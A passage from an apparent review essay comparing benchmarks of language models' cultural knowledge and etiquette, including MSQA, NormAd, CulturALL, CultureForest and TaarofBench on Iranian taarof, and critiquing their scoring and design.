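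Some of these faults also count more than others against quizzes in general. With enough money, a team could recruit 200 farmers and shopkeepers in each region of Nigeria, which would reduce platform bias and make the quiz less dependent on a few annotators and on national borders. But the team would still have to write questions with one correct answer, which only work where people agree.

Researchers can at least check whether people agree before assuming that they do. In *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), Pothugunta and Lalor used cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that infers shared beliefs from how people's answers agree. They applied it to World Values Survey answers from people and models for ten countries, some ethnically diverse and some not. The models often misrepresented the pattern of agreement, either failing to form a coherent consensus or producing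 one that was far too uniform.

### The case for quizzes

A model can't respond properly to a custom or an allusion it doesn't recognize, however well it writes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, call local knowledge necessary but not sufficient for cultural alignment. If they are right, a low quiz score is more informative than a high one. A model that knows nothing about Iranian courtesy will mishandle the tired visitor in Shiraz, but even one that can describe taarof perfectly might do no better.

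Passing a fact item may not be strictly necessary for practical skill. Like the people in Shiraz who can't state the rule, a model trained on thousands of Persian conversations might offer the tea again and still fail the fact item. But a model that fails hundreds of varied questions about Iran is unlikely to have that much undetected practical skill.

Fixed answers also let people settle disputes. Each question in MSQA comes with at least one source, so a reader who doubts an answer can look it up. A model judge scored CAB-Igbo's explanations far higher than a linguist did, but no source could show which of them was right.

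Quizzes are also inexpensive to run. Chen and colleagues collected more than 110,000 answers from 21 models. Of the wrong answers, 47% misidentified a practice, belief or symbol, and 21% confused historical events or dates. Developers can use this breakdown to decide which training data to add. Fixed answers also let researchers compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. When their stated confidence was above 90%, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time.

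Finally, quizzes can expose cultural assumptions in tests that aren't supposed to be about culture. MMLU is a widely used set of English multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, and developers often translate it to test models in other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 people review 2,850 of its questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the cultural labels on those questions, 86.5% were Western. Translated questions still require this knowledge, so a test in Yoruba can depend on knowing about voting behaviour in the United States.

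Singh and colleagues then compared 14 models from 2024. The models' rankings on the culturally sensitive questions differed from those on the full sample by an average of 7.3 positions per language, compared with 3.7 for the remaining questions. These figures appear to be totals for all 14 models, so the average model moved about half a place on the culturally sensitive questions. In Chinese, 12 of the 14 changed rank, but none by more than three places.

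Some of that movement in the rankings would occur even if culture made no difference. The remaining questions make up 72% of the full sample, so rankings based on them are bound to resemble the overall ones. The sensitive questions are fewer, so chance affects their rankings more, and they come mostly from the humanities and social sciences. The rankings are therefore weaker evidence than the count of Western questions, but that count is reason enough to report the two groups separately.

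### What MSQA and TriviaRoomQA found

MSQA, from July 2026, has 1,064 open-answer questions in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote them from sources in their own language, such as Japan's national library and Indonesian news sites. Each question must belong to a particular cultural setting, concern a fact established by the end of 2023, and have exactly one short answer that doesn't change over time. It must also help to separate models that know a culture well from those that know it superficially. An audit found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

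The main score, *F*, depends on the share of correct answers, *c*, and the share of questions the model declined to answer, *n*. The definition simplifies to

*F* = *c*/(1 − *n*/2),

so declining a question costs a model less than answering it wrongly. Here are five of the 21 models:

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | *F*, all languages | *F*, French | *F*, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
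| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% | 68.7 | 79.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 55.6 | 66.5 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% | 52.8 | 67.8 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.4% | 1.6% | 48.0% | 50.8 | 55.1 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 49.0 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

Claude Opus 4.7's low score on Chinese probably has more to do with declining to answer than with uneven cultural coverage, which is what Chen and colleagues infer when they say that the model "collapses" on Chinese. It declined far more often than its predecessor, which scored 43.9 on Chinese, and gave the fewest wrong answers of all 21 models. It is unlikely to have lost most of the earlier version's knowledge of China. For a user, "I don't know" is better than a confident mistake about a funeral custom, though *F* gives it only limited credit.

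Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge, but it only checked whether each answer contained the reference answer. This left little room for bias towards its own answers, so such bias is unlikely to explain the 13-point lead.

Chen and colleagues also compared a smaller group of models on MSQA and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in English. Qwen 3.5 Plus fell from second place on SimpleQA to eighth on MSQA, while GPT-5.2 rose from seventh to third. A good SimpleQA score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will answer questions about local facts.

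TriviaRoomQA, also from July 2026, uses questions that people wrote for other people. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, took them from a free French quiz website. The set has 8,640 multiple-choice questions in French, 3,300 of which are also available in English and four other European languages. All 30 models tested were open and had 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how the best commercial models would perform.

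The models did well on history and geography but worse on music, films, celebrities and news. All 30 knew the diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four knew what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant. Far more teenagers could answer the second question than the first. Models seem to know best what encyclopedias cover, so a quiz made from encyclopedic facts may overestimate their knowledge of what people talk about.

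In a small comparison, five French speakers answered questions on the models' six best and six worst topics. The models scored higher than the people on the best topics and lower on the worst, partly because the topics were chosen by the models' scores. On the worst topics, the models were close to guessing even on the beginner questions, while people did gradually worse as the questions got harder. A person who knows the obscure facts about a singer nearly always knows the famous ones too.

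TriviaRoomQA also shows that comparisons between cultures can mislead. The models scored higher on questions about Africa than on those about Europe, but the African questions include well-documented subjects such as ancient Egypt, while the European ones ask about French cheeses, Belgian beers and forgotten comedians. Mosolova and Seddah warn against reading the scores as a measure of cultural competence.

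Both benchmarks have reliable answers because they include only certain kinds of questions. MSQA's rules exclude changing customs and questions on which people in the culture disagree, and many of the critics' examples are of these kinds. The case for quizzes is strong for the stable parts of a culture, but a score on MSQA is very little evidence of how well a model understands the rest.

### Adapting a product to a place

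Zhou and colleagues concede that developers can do a lot without building a system that understands culture. Software companies have long practised localization, which means adapting a product to the places where they sell it, for example by translating menus and changing currencies and date formats. They don't expect the product to understand the local culture. Zhou and colleagues think much current work on culture would make more sense as localization. Their examples include a shopping assistant that doesn't buy food forbidden by the user's religion and an image generator that draws the local banknotes.

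A quiz has a clearer purpose when it tests a model for a localized product. The developer has to decide what the product is for and who will use it, and those decisions determine which facts matter. For a recipe app in Morocco, a few hundred questions about ingredients and their substitutes would be a sensible test. The developer could check whether the questions cover what the app needs, which no one can do for Moroccan culture as a whole.

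Nationality may be the wrong way to group users for some products. Zhou and colleagues suggest that for a health chatbot, how much medical vocabulary users understand may matter more than their country.

A quiz isn't enough even here, because a model may answer questions about the facts correctly and still not use them in other tasks, as Miao and colleagues found with units of measurement. A developer would need to quiz the model and also test the finished app with ordinary requests.

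### Whether models know which countries are alike

A third position is that facts matter, but so does how they fit together. The national dish of Senegal is one fact, while the similarity between Senegalese cooking and that of neighbouring countries is a pattern. The position paper *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) argued that researchers should measure a model's awareness of how cultures vary as well as its knowledge of each one. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, tests this awareness in eight models across 170 countries and nine subjects, including food, religion, holidays and currency.

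*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an account from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, explains the method. The researchers ask a model the same question about every country and record the probability it gives to each possible answer. They then compare these probabilities for every pair of countries, producing a large table of how similar the model's answers are for each pair. They summarize the table with its effective rank, which measures how many distinct patterns it contains, and its spectral gap ratio, which measures how far the countries share one dominant pattern.

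A simplified example with six imaginary countries shows what the numbers do. Let the similarity of each pair run from 0 to 1. The eigenvalues of the table, *λ*₁ to *λ*₆ from largest to smallest, measure the strength of its independent patterns. With *p*ᵢ as each eigenvalue's share of their sum, simple versions of the two measures are

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ) and gap = (*λ*₁ − *λ*₂)/*λ*₁.

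| Subject | Similarity between the six countries | Effective rank | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 1 for every pair | 1 | 1 |
| Currency | 0 for every pair | 6 | 0 |
| Religion | 1 within two groups of three, 0 between the groups | 2 | 0 |
| Food | 0.3 for every pair | 5.0 | 0.72 |

Food and currency both have many patterns, but only food has a large gap, because the countries share some staples. The researchers expect the same of real data. Yet none of the eight models got food right. GPT-2, from 2019, treated all countries as alike on every subject, and the other seven treated food like currency, as if each country's cooking were unrelated to any other's. The researchers conclude that models learn cuisines as separate stereotyped labels.

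The human data give this only partial support. Eighty people from 16 world regions ranked the nine subjects by how much they expected the answers to vary between countries. They put convenience food near the least variable end, which contradicts those seven models, but they put national dishes near the most variable end, close to currency, as the models did. A single ranking by variation can't show whether people also see the family resemblances between cuisines. It also records people's expectations, not how similar the cultures are.

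The similarity measure may also be partly responsible. Ghana's jollof rice and Senegal's *thieboudienne* are closely related dishes with different names. If the comparison treats each name as a separate answer, a model's answers for the two countries will appear to have nothing in common, even if the model can accurately describe how the dishes are related.

Larger models weren't consistently better. The best was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, ahead of the version with 70 billion. The study included no large commercial models, so it can't show whether they also link foods to the wrong places.

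The researchers also tested whether the measure predicts how well models do on a practical task. Six models recommended recipes in 1,200 conversations with simulated users, whom GPT-4o played based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. According to MBZUAI, the Llama models, which had done well on the similarity measure, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. The Gemma models, which had done well on older factual tests, did worse.

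Knowledge quizzes usually lack this kind of evidence, but it comes from six models, several of them from the same families. Llama models may ask more questions for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of cuisines. Seven of the volunteers later rated some of the conversations without knowing which model had produced them. Their rankings were similar to the automatic judge's, but they found the recipes repetitive and full of clichés.

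## NormAd and CulturALL: applying cultural knowledge to a situation

A direct way to test whether a model can apply its knowledge of a culture is to describe a situation and ask for a judgment, as in the item about Reza and the tea. If the judgment has a fixed answer, the test is as easy to score as a quiz. NormAd uses this method for etiquette, and CulturALL uses it for many kinds of everyday tasks.

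### One story with three amounts of help

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) is based on the Cultural Atlas, a website that explains other countries' customs to the Australian public. GPT-4 Turbo turned the site's etiquette entries for 75 countries into 2,633 very short stories. *NormAd* classed the entries on taarof as "basic etiquette". For each story, GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the rule behind it and a "value", a more general statement of the rule's purpose. The stories never mention a place, so a model's only information about the setting is the context that the testers add.

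In a story written for Egypt, Michael is at a dinner party at his friend Tom's house. He eagerly finishes his plate and makes sure it is completely empty, because he wants to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this was acceptable, and it can answer yes, no or neither. The reference answer is no. The testers give the story with one of three contexts:

1. The country. The model sees only "Egypt". It has to recall that guests there leave a little food, and recognize that an empty plate breaks the custom.
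2. The country and the value. The model also reads that respect and appreciation for the host's effort matter. Rao and colleagues mean this as a hint, but Michael is trying to show appreciation, so it could just as well push a model towards "yes".
3. The rule. The model reads that it is correct to leave a small amount of food as a sign of abundance and appreciation. It only has to compare the rule with the story.

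A model that fails when given the country but succeeds when given the rule can apply the custom and either hadn't learned it or didn't recall it. GPT-3.5 behaved much like this on a similar story about a guest called Chris, which it judged wrongly when given the value and correctly when given the rule. A model that fails even with the rule has trouble applying it. In another story, Emily tells her host that she can't possibly accept a gift, then takes it when the host insists. GPT-3.5 called her behaviour unacceptable, even though the rule it was given was to decline politely before accepting.

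In 2024 the best models got 51–56% of the stories right when given only the country and 59–63% when also given the value. With the rule, GPT-4 reached 87.6% and Mistral 7B 81.8%, though GPT-4 had an advantage because a version of it wrote the stories. Two graduate students scored 95.6% with the rule on 480 stories. Students from India, China and South Korea scored 91.6% with the country and the value, but on only 12 stories per country, and nobody tested people with the country alone.

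Rao and colleagues also tested the models with no context. Averaged over the three possible answers, GPT-4 got 44% right without context and 49% when told the country, while Mistral got 48% and 54%. The models would therefore have got most of their correct answers without knowing the country, by relying on general good manners or by guessing.

### The stories whose answer is "neither"

Newer models have the same large drop between the rule and the country, but much of it has little to do with culture. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, tested seven models on a corrected release of 2,615 stories. These are the scores of the two strongest, with GPT-5.6 running in a version that doesn't reason before answering:

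| Model and context | All stories | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" | Answer "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rule | 92.8% | 96.3% | 96.9% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, country and value | 71.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, country | 65.3% | 96.2% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6, rule | 89.5% | 98.3% | 96.2% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6, country and value | 62.6% | 96.5% | 73.9% | 10.2% |
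| GPT-5.6, country | 55.9% | 96.5% | 62.3% | 1.0% |

NormAd creates its "neither" stories by pairing a story with an unrelated rule. One story is about whether a guest greets the host and thanks her before leaving, while its rule is about dressing neatly. When the prompt includes the rule, "neither" is a sensible answer. When the prompt gives only the country, the model gets the story, which was written for Austria, and the word "Peru", but the reference answer still depends on the missing dress rule. The prompt also doesn't explain what "neither" means.

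Stories whose correct answer is "neither" make up 30.5% of the set, so a model that never gives that answer but judges every other story correctly scores 69.5%. These stories account for about 93% of Gemini's drop in accuracy when it is given the country instead of the rule, and 64% of GPT-5.6's. On the remaining stories, Gemini's accuracy fell only from about 97% to 94%.

Singh and colleagues added a definition of "neither" to the prompt. On average over the seven models, this raised the share of "neither" stories answered correctly by 33 percentage points when the prompt gave the rule, but by 12 when it gave only the country. With the rule, the definition also lowered accuracy on the other stories by 13 points. Part of the gain came from explicitly allowing "neither" as an answer, since a vague sentence that didn't define the term also raised the share.

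They then asked separately whether the rule applies to the story and whether the action is acceptable. When shown the rule, the five small open models answered that it didn't apply 38 points more often, on average, when a character had broken it than when a character had followed it. These models apparently treated "wrong" as "irrelevant". The two larger models didn't do this.

The stories whose answer is "no" are the best evidence about cultural knowledge, because a model that always answers "yes" fails them. GPT-5.6 accepted few violations when given the rule, but its score on these stories fell by 34 points when it was given only the country, which shows a gap in its knowledge or recall. Gemini lost less than six points. It may have learned the customs, but the wording of the stories may also help it. For example, a story would be unlikely to mention that Michael made sure his plate was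 completely empty unless a rule made that relevant. Running Gemini with no context, as Rao and colleagues did with the older models, would show how much the wording helps.

### How the makers of CulturALL built it

NormAd's stories are all in English and all about manners. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, April 2026) has 2,610 items in 14 languages, covering about 51 regions. Its 16 topics include finance, health and pets. Each item has a scenario, a question and a short reference answer, and GPT-4o checks the model's answer against the reference. As in Tuguesice-PT, the model often has to infer the culture from the language and local details.

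Lin and colleagues first used GPT-4o to help draw up the list of topics and sample situations. Fifteen volunteers then wrote items from their own experience or adapted ideas from items in other languages. GPT-4o drafted more items by adding scenarios to questions from older benchmarks, including CulturalBench, and by rewriting posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu.

Next, three models tried each draft. If at least two of them got it right, a volunteer tried to make it harder, for example by replacing Hong Kong with one of its lesser-known hiking trails, adding a detail that changes the answer, or combining two questions into one. Finally, the volunteers checked one another's items and GPT-4o's, and rejected about 17%.

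Despite the number of languages, some of the material comes from people outside the cultures it describes. Chinese volunteers who had studied Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese covered those four languages. Searches on Xiaohongshu were in Chinese, even for countries like Spain, so some items probably reflect what Chinese travellers notice there.

One of Lin and colleagues' examples is a question in Chinese about choosing flowers in late August. The model has to understand the question, work out which festival falls then, recall its customs and what different flowers stand for, and combine these facts. Suppose the festival is Qixi, when couples give each other presents. Roses would suit the day, but white chrysanthemums, which many Chinese people associate with funerals, would not. A model that overlooked the festival would get the item wrong, as would one that remembered it but didn't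 know about chrysanthemums.

### A best score of 44.48%

Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search did best, with 44.48%. Without search it scored 37.9%, about the same as GPT-5 (37.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (36.7%). These models are all from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

The scores are low partly because of the benchmark's design. Lin and colleagues made easy drafts harder and removed every item that all 15 combinations of model and settings answered correctly. The best score is therefore a poor guide to how often Gemini would fail in ordinary use. They also give no score for local people, who might disagree with some of the reference answers.

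Lin and colleagues don't count the kinds of error, but their comparisons give some clues:

- Missing facts explain some of the errors. Web search gave Gemini 6.6 more points, which is about a tenth of what it had been getting wrong. It made little difference to the Qwen models.
- More reasoning helped one model and not another. Gemini gained five points when it could reason for as long as it chose instead of for 128 tokens. GPT-5 scored about 37% at every setting.
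- Difficulty with the local language is probably not the main cause. When GPT-4o translated the items into English, Gemini's score fell by eight points, perhaps because the translations removed hints about which country was meant.

Chen and colleagues did classify the errors on MSQA's fact questions. Mistaken local terms and idioms were the third largest group, at 19%, after misidentified practices and confused history. Web search also gave only limited and uneven gains on these questions.

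### Missing knowledge or weak reasoning

A model might get the flower question wrong because it lacks a fact or because it can't combine the facts it has. In *Macaron*, Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes by labelling each question with the kind of reasoning it needs and the part of culture it concerns. They wrote 100 question templates with blanks, covering seven types of reasoning and 22 cultural aspects. People from 20 countries filled in the blanks for their own culture, in English and in a local language. Three other local people then answered every multiple-choice question, and all three agreed on about 91%.

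Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the 21 models, at 86.5%. Mathematical questions were the hardest type for 20 of the 21. The five hardest templates all begin or end with a count, such as how many of four gifts would suit a friend's wedding in a given country. The models averaged 37.5% on the gift template, compared with 92.5% on guessing a friend's country of birth from a last name. Elsetohy and colleagues attribute the difficulty of these questions to a "double burden", because a model can fail either to recall the facts or to count correctly.

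But the wedding question needs four cultural judgments, while the last-name question needs one. Suppose two of the four gifts are suitable and a model judges each gift correctly 80% of the time. Even if it never miscounts, it will reach the right total about 51% of the time. A model that guessed at random whether each gift was suitable would get 37.5%, the same as the average score. The low scores could therefore come entirely from not knowing which gifts are suitable. Asking about each gift separately before asking for the total would show whether counting is a problem.

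The comparison between cultural aspects has a similar weakness. Naming was the easiest aspect, at 92.5%, but the last-name template has the same score, so the result for the whole aspect apparently comes from one question form. Letting models reason before they answer raised DeepSeek v3.1's score by 6.5 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.6, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 4.5. If weak reasoning were the main problem, this should have helped consistently.

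*CultureForest* (2026) has a better method, because it first checks what the model knows. Each question describes a situation governed by three norms from the Cultural Atlas. A model counts as knowing a norm if it accepts a statement of the norm as true and rejects the opposite statement. If *K* is the share of the three norms that the model knows, its chance of answering correctly is

*P*(correct) = Σₖ *P*(correct | *K* = *k*) × *P*(*K* = *k*), for *k* = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

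The first factor measures how well a model does with a given amount of knowledge, and the second measures how much it knows. Strong models did better on the questions where they knew most of the norms. For the smallest models, knowing the norms made almost no difference, so they failed to apply what they knew. GPT-5.2 knew the fewest norms of the top models but had the highest accuracy. Putting the norms in the prompt helped every model but did not remove all the errors.

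This is good evidence that knowing a norm and using it are different abilities, but the size of the gap is uncertain. In this part of the test, the model judges four possible actions one at a time and must get all four right, as in the Hard version of CulturalBench. GPT-5.2 scored 92% when it could pick the best action and 53% when it had to judge each one. Some of the norms also allow exceptions, so a model could know a norm and reasonably call a breach acceptable, which the test would count as a failure to apply it.

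When models wrote their own answers, they rarely broke a norm but more often left it out. For strict norms, GPT-5.2's answers complied about 66% of the time, broke the norm about 0.5% of the time and otherwise didn't address it. A user who asks how to behave at an Egyptian dinner could get polite advice that never mentions the plate. A test in which models only judge someone else's behaviour can't detect this omission, because the story already mentions the plate.

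### What the story has already decided

These tests require more than a quiz does, because a model has to recognize a custom in a description of what somebody did. But the writers have already done much of the interpreting by choosing which details to include. Michael's story mentions his plate because the rule is about plates. At a real dinner, he would also have to deal with the seating, the toasts and a remark about his host's mother, and work out for himself which of these mattered.

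The story also leaves out details that might make an Egyptian hesitate over the answer. Michael may be a foreigner whom nobody expects to know the custom, or Tom may have just pressed a third helping on him. Even without such details, the answer is less certain than the scoring implies, because leaving some food can be correct without finishing it being unacceptable. Tom might be delighted, or he might fill the plate again. The three possible answers, "yes", "no" and "neither", can't describe a small breach of custom that the host wouldn't mind.

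CulturALL requires the model to infer more, because an item may not name the culture and a small detail can change the answer. But Lin and colleagues required answers to be objective and as brief as possible, and converted questions to multiple choice when free answers would not have been objective. They acknowledge that this excludes free-text writing. A question about which flowers to give can have a fixed answer because some flowers are clearly wrong for the day, but what to write on the card depends on the couple. A model that had to write the card, or play one of the couple as in TaarofBench's role-play, would have to identify for itself which details matter.

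## TaarofBench: replying when the polite meaning differs from the literal one

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a benchmark in which the model plays one of the people in a scene and has to write what that person says next. The paper illustrates this with a taxi ride in Iran, at the end of which the driver may turn down the fare and say, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank him and get out, but an Iranian passenger would recognize the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying.

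### What taarof covers

According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Taʿārof*, the word "taarof" comes from the Arabic for "becoming acquainted" and covers many ways Iranians mark differences in status, mostly by raising the other person and lowering themselves. Some of these are word choices. A polite speaker talks of "offering" you something instead of giving it, describes your giving something in return as a kindness or even a mercy, and may replace "I" with a word for "servant".

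The rest consists of gestures, such as letting someone else go through a door first, giving up the best seat, and making or refusing generous offers. Iranians of every religion and language group practise taarof, including young people who complain about it.

Some of the offers are sincere, but according to Encyclopaedia Iranica it is often difficult to tell which. A person who hesitates over a generous offer may be told "please don't do taarof", which could presumably be taarof as well. Either answer can please the host, who is proud to have given something if the guest accepts and glad to have offered if the guest manages to refuse. People also use taarof to get their way. A speaker who takes the humbler position casts the other person as the superior, who then finds it hard to refuse a request.

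### How a scene is specified and graded

Sadr and colleagues collected 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural sources and wrote scenes around them. Each scene has six parts. Two of their examples look like this:

| Part | First scene | Second scene |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | An office in Iran | A meeting in Iran |
| User's role | Boss | Employee |
| Model's role | Employee | CEO |
| Context | The boss gets up to pour some coffee | The meeting is over, and the employee has brought traditional drinks for everyone |
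| Utterance | "Do you want some coffee?" | "Would you like to try some?" |
| Expected behaviour | Decline at first, out of politeness | Accept, because declining could seem disrespectful |

The model receives everything except the expected behaviour and writes the next turn in the conversation. GPT-4 then receives the whole scene, the reply and the expected behaviour, and gives a yes-or-no judgement on whether the reply matches that behaviour.

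GPT-4's labels matched the team's hand labels on 47 of 50 replies (94%). With so few replies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 99%. High agreement is plausible, though, because GPT-4 only had to check each reply against a sentence saying what the reply should do, which requires no knowledge of taarof and is much easier than judging without an expected answer.

In both scenes in the table, someone at work offers a drink. A model that has learned only that Iranians decline at first will get the second one wrong. About 70% of the benchmark's scenes call for taarof, and it would be out of place in the rest.

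The scenes also cover different points in an exchange. In 43.9% of them, the model has to begin the taarof. In 25.5%, it has to recognize a formula and respond to it, for instance by politely refusing an invitation. In the other 30.6%, it has to return the other person's taarof, such as by insisting on paying the bill.

The paper's main text gives the number of scenes written by people as 100, but its details on training give 150. The second figure must be right, because GPT-4 wrote two variants of each scene, changing things like the place and the roles, and the full set has 450 scenes.

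### A model that is always direct

Sadr and colleagues tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B further trained on Persian text. The models got between 34% and 42% right on the scenes that call for taarof, and between 76% and 93% on the others.

The second range does not by itself show that the models know when taarof is out of place. A model that knew nothing about Iran, but accepted every offer and said exactly what it wanted, would get all of those scenes right, because the expected behaviour in most of them is to accept. A high score on these scenes is meaningful only if the model also does well on the rest.

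The following table compares that model, and one that always uses taarof, with the 33 people who answered 30 of the scenes. They were 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (people with a family background in the language) and 11 non-Iranians. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Who replies | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place | Overall, weighted 70 to 30 | Plain average of the two |
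|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that is always direct | 0% | 100% | 30% | 50% |
| Model that always uses taarof | 100% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% | 54% | 62% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% | 68% | 74% |
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% | 85% | 86% |

The overall score ranks the second imaginary model above the heritage speakers, although it would refuse a souvenir at a gala dinner and, as a student in a cooking class, a taste of the instructor's cake. It also beats all five real models, whose overall scores run from 52.0% to 56.2%. The plain average is fairer because either habit on its own earns only 50%. (The highest of those overall scores, 56.2% for DeepSeek V3, doesn't fit its other results. It got 36.6% on the scenes that call for taarof, and even with 93% on the rest it would have about 54%.)

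Llama 3 scored highest among the models on the scenes that call for taarof, with 41.7%, almost the same as the non-Iranians. Some of the non-Iranians' mistakes came from following different norms of politeness. In one scene, a guest who is full has already turned down chocolate a couple of times, and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." One participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

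All five models did best on scenes about gifts. Sadr and colleagues suggest this is because refusing a gift at first is also good manners in China, Japan and the Arab world, so the models had more chances to learn it. The hardest scenes were about compliments and about making requests.

### The same scenes in Persian

When Sadr and colleagues translated the scenes that call for taarof into Persian, every model improved. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points, Claude 25.2, Llama 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. The English scenes already said "in Iran", so the improvement didn't come just from knowing the country.

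Zhang and colleagues found that models recall local facts more easily in the local language, and the same may be true of manners. A simpler possible explanation is that Persian has stock phrases for declining tea and insisting on the bill, and a model continuing a Persian conversation is likely to produce them because they so often come next. English has few equivalents, so in English the model has to infer that a refusal is in order and then phrase it. If this is right, the gain should be largest where a stock phrase exists and smaller for something like keeping quiet about a holiday destination until your grandfather has spoken. Part of the gain could also come from GPT-4, the judge, scoring Persian replies more leniently, and a check on 50 replies is too small to show whether it does.

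The second figure is the relevant one for anyone writing to DeepSeek V3 in Persian. It was already higher than the heritage speakers' 60.0%, though those speakers answered only some of the scenes.

In another experiment, the team kept the scenes in English but removed "in Iran". Scores changed little for GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek, but fell 11.7 points for Llama and 4.5 for Dorna. Without the country, there is little reason to expect taarof. A scene about a compliment in a chess class could take place in Chicago, where "Thanks, I've been practising" is a good answer. It was sensible for Llama to use less taarof, and the drop shouldn't count against the smaller models. The larger models' steady scores are more worrying, because they suggest that the words "in Iran" had hardly affected their replies.

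### Polite and still wrong

Sadr and colleagues also ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel program that classifies text by how polite it is. Polite Guard rated 84.5% of the replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met the Iranian expectation. So at least 42.8% of the replies were rated polite or somewhat polite but didn't meet that expectation.

One reply to a co-worker who offers to share some lunch is: "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." The sentence itself is fine, and it would even be the right reply to the employee who brought drinks for everyone. Whether it fits depends on who made the offer and what they would give up, so a program that reads only the reply can't tell the two situations apart, however well it is trained. Developers who use general politeness ratings to check whether a model replies appropriately will miss this kind of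 mistake.

A model can also behave as expected for a bad reason, which GPT-4's yes-or-no judgement doesn't catch. When a woman offered her co-worker some lunch, GPT-4o declined, saying it wasn't appropriate in Iran for the two of them to share food, "especially given our genders". Declining was the expected behaviour, but the reason was a stereotype and would probably have offended the co-worker. Claude gave up the last seat on a bus, explaining that ladies should be offered one. Both models answered as men, although neither had been told it was playing one.

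To measure the effect of gender, the team made 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether a person was a man or a woman. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6% of the scenes with a woman and 30.9% of those with a man, while Claude did so in 46.4% and 32.7%. Some research suggests that Iranians use more taarof with women, so part of this difference may reflect how people actually behave. But the expected behaviour was the same for both, so a model that refuses offers only out of gallantry toward women would fail the matching scenes with men.

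In one scene about a car trip, the score depended on the reason the model gave. A grandfather offers his grandchild the front seat. Before training on taarof, Llama asked to sit in the back because it liked looking out of the window, which was marked wrong. After training, it asked to sit in the back so as not to take his seat, which was marked right. The grandfather gets the front seat in both replies. The first may be more graceful, because a grandchild who invents a liking for the back seat spares him the feeling that someone is giving something up for him. In Geertz's terms, the thin description of the two replies is nearly the same, and the judge has to decide what the grandchild is doing.

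### Teaching a small model taarof

Sadr and colleagues tried three ways of improving Llama 3 8B. The simplest was to put 12 examples in the prompt, one for each topic. They also used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce replies like the good ones it is shown, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of replies to the same scene to favour the better one. They then tested the model on 105 scenes, with all their variants, that they had kept out of training.

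| Llama 3 8B | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| With 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | Not reported |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| After DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

The percentages are consistent with 78 scenes of the first kind and 27 of the second. On those counts, the model got 46 scenes right after supervised fine-tuning, only one more than when it was given the 12 examples. The fine-tuned model scored 93.5% on the scenes it had trained on, so it mostly learned how to answer those particular scenes.

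DPO did much better, scoring 79.5%, close to the native speakers' 81.8%. The model's score on the other scenes also rose slightly, whereas it would have collapsed if the model had learned to refuse everything. That is encouraging, although the rise is only two scenes, and the 27 scenes are variants of nine originals. The trained model's plain average is 75%, about the same as the heritage speakers'.

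Two things weaken this result a little. With 150 originals for 30 types of taarof, most of the types in the held-out scenes had probably come up in training, so the model only had to recognize a familiar rule in a new place. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training replies, labelled others and graded the results, so the model may have learned GPT-4's version of good taarof. One reply that passed used the words "You're a guest in our home" to insist on paying for popcorn at the cinema.

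Still, the 12 examples raised the score by 20 points without changing the model, so it must already have contained much of the knowledge without using it.

### What a definition would miss

A quiz would test taarof with a question such as "What is taarof?" One task in *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a method for getting models to write out the norms that bear on a situation, comes close. An Iranian host offers a guest more food, and the model has to say what "conventional two-step manner" of responding the guest should follow. The wording reveals that a convention applies and that it has two steps. In a TaarofBench scenario, a boss asks whether an employee wants coffee, and the model has to recognize on its own that a social convention applies.

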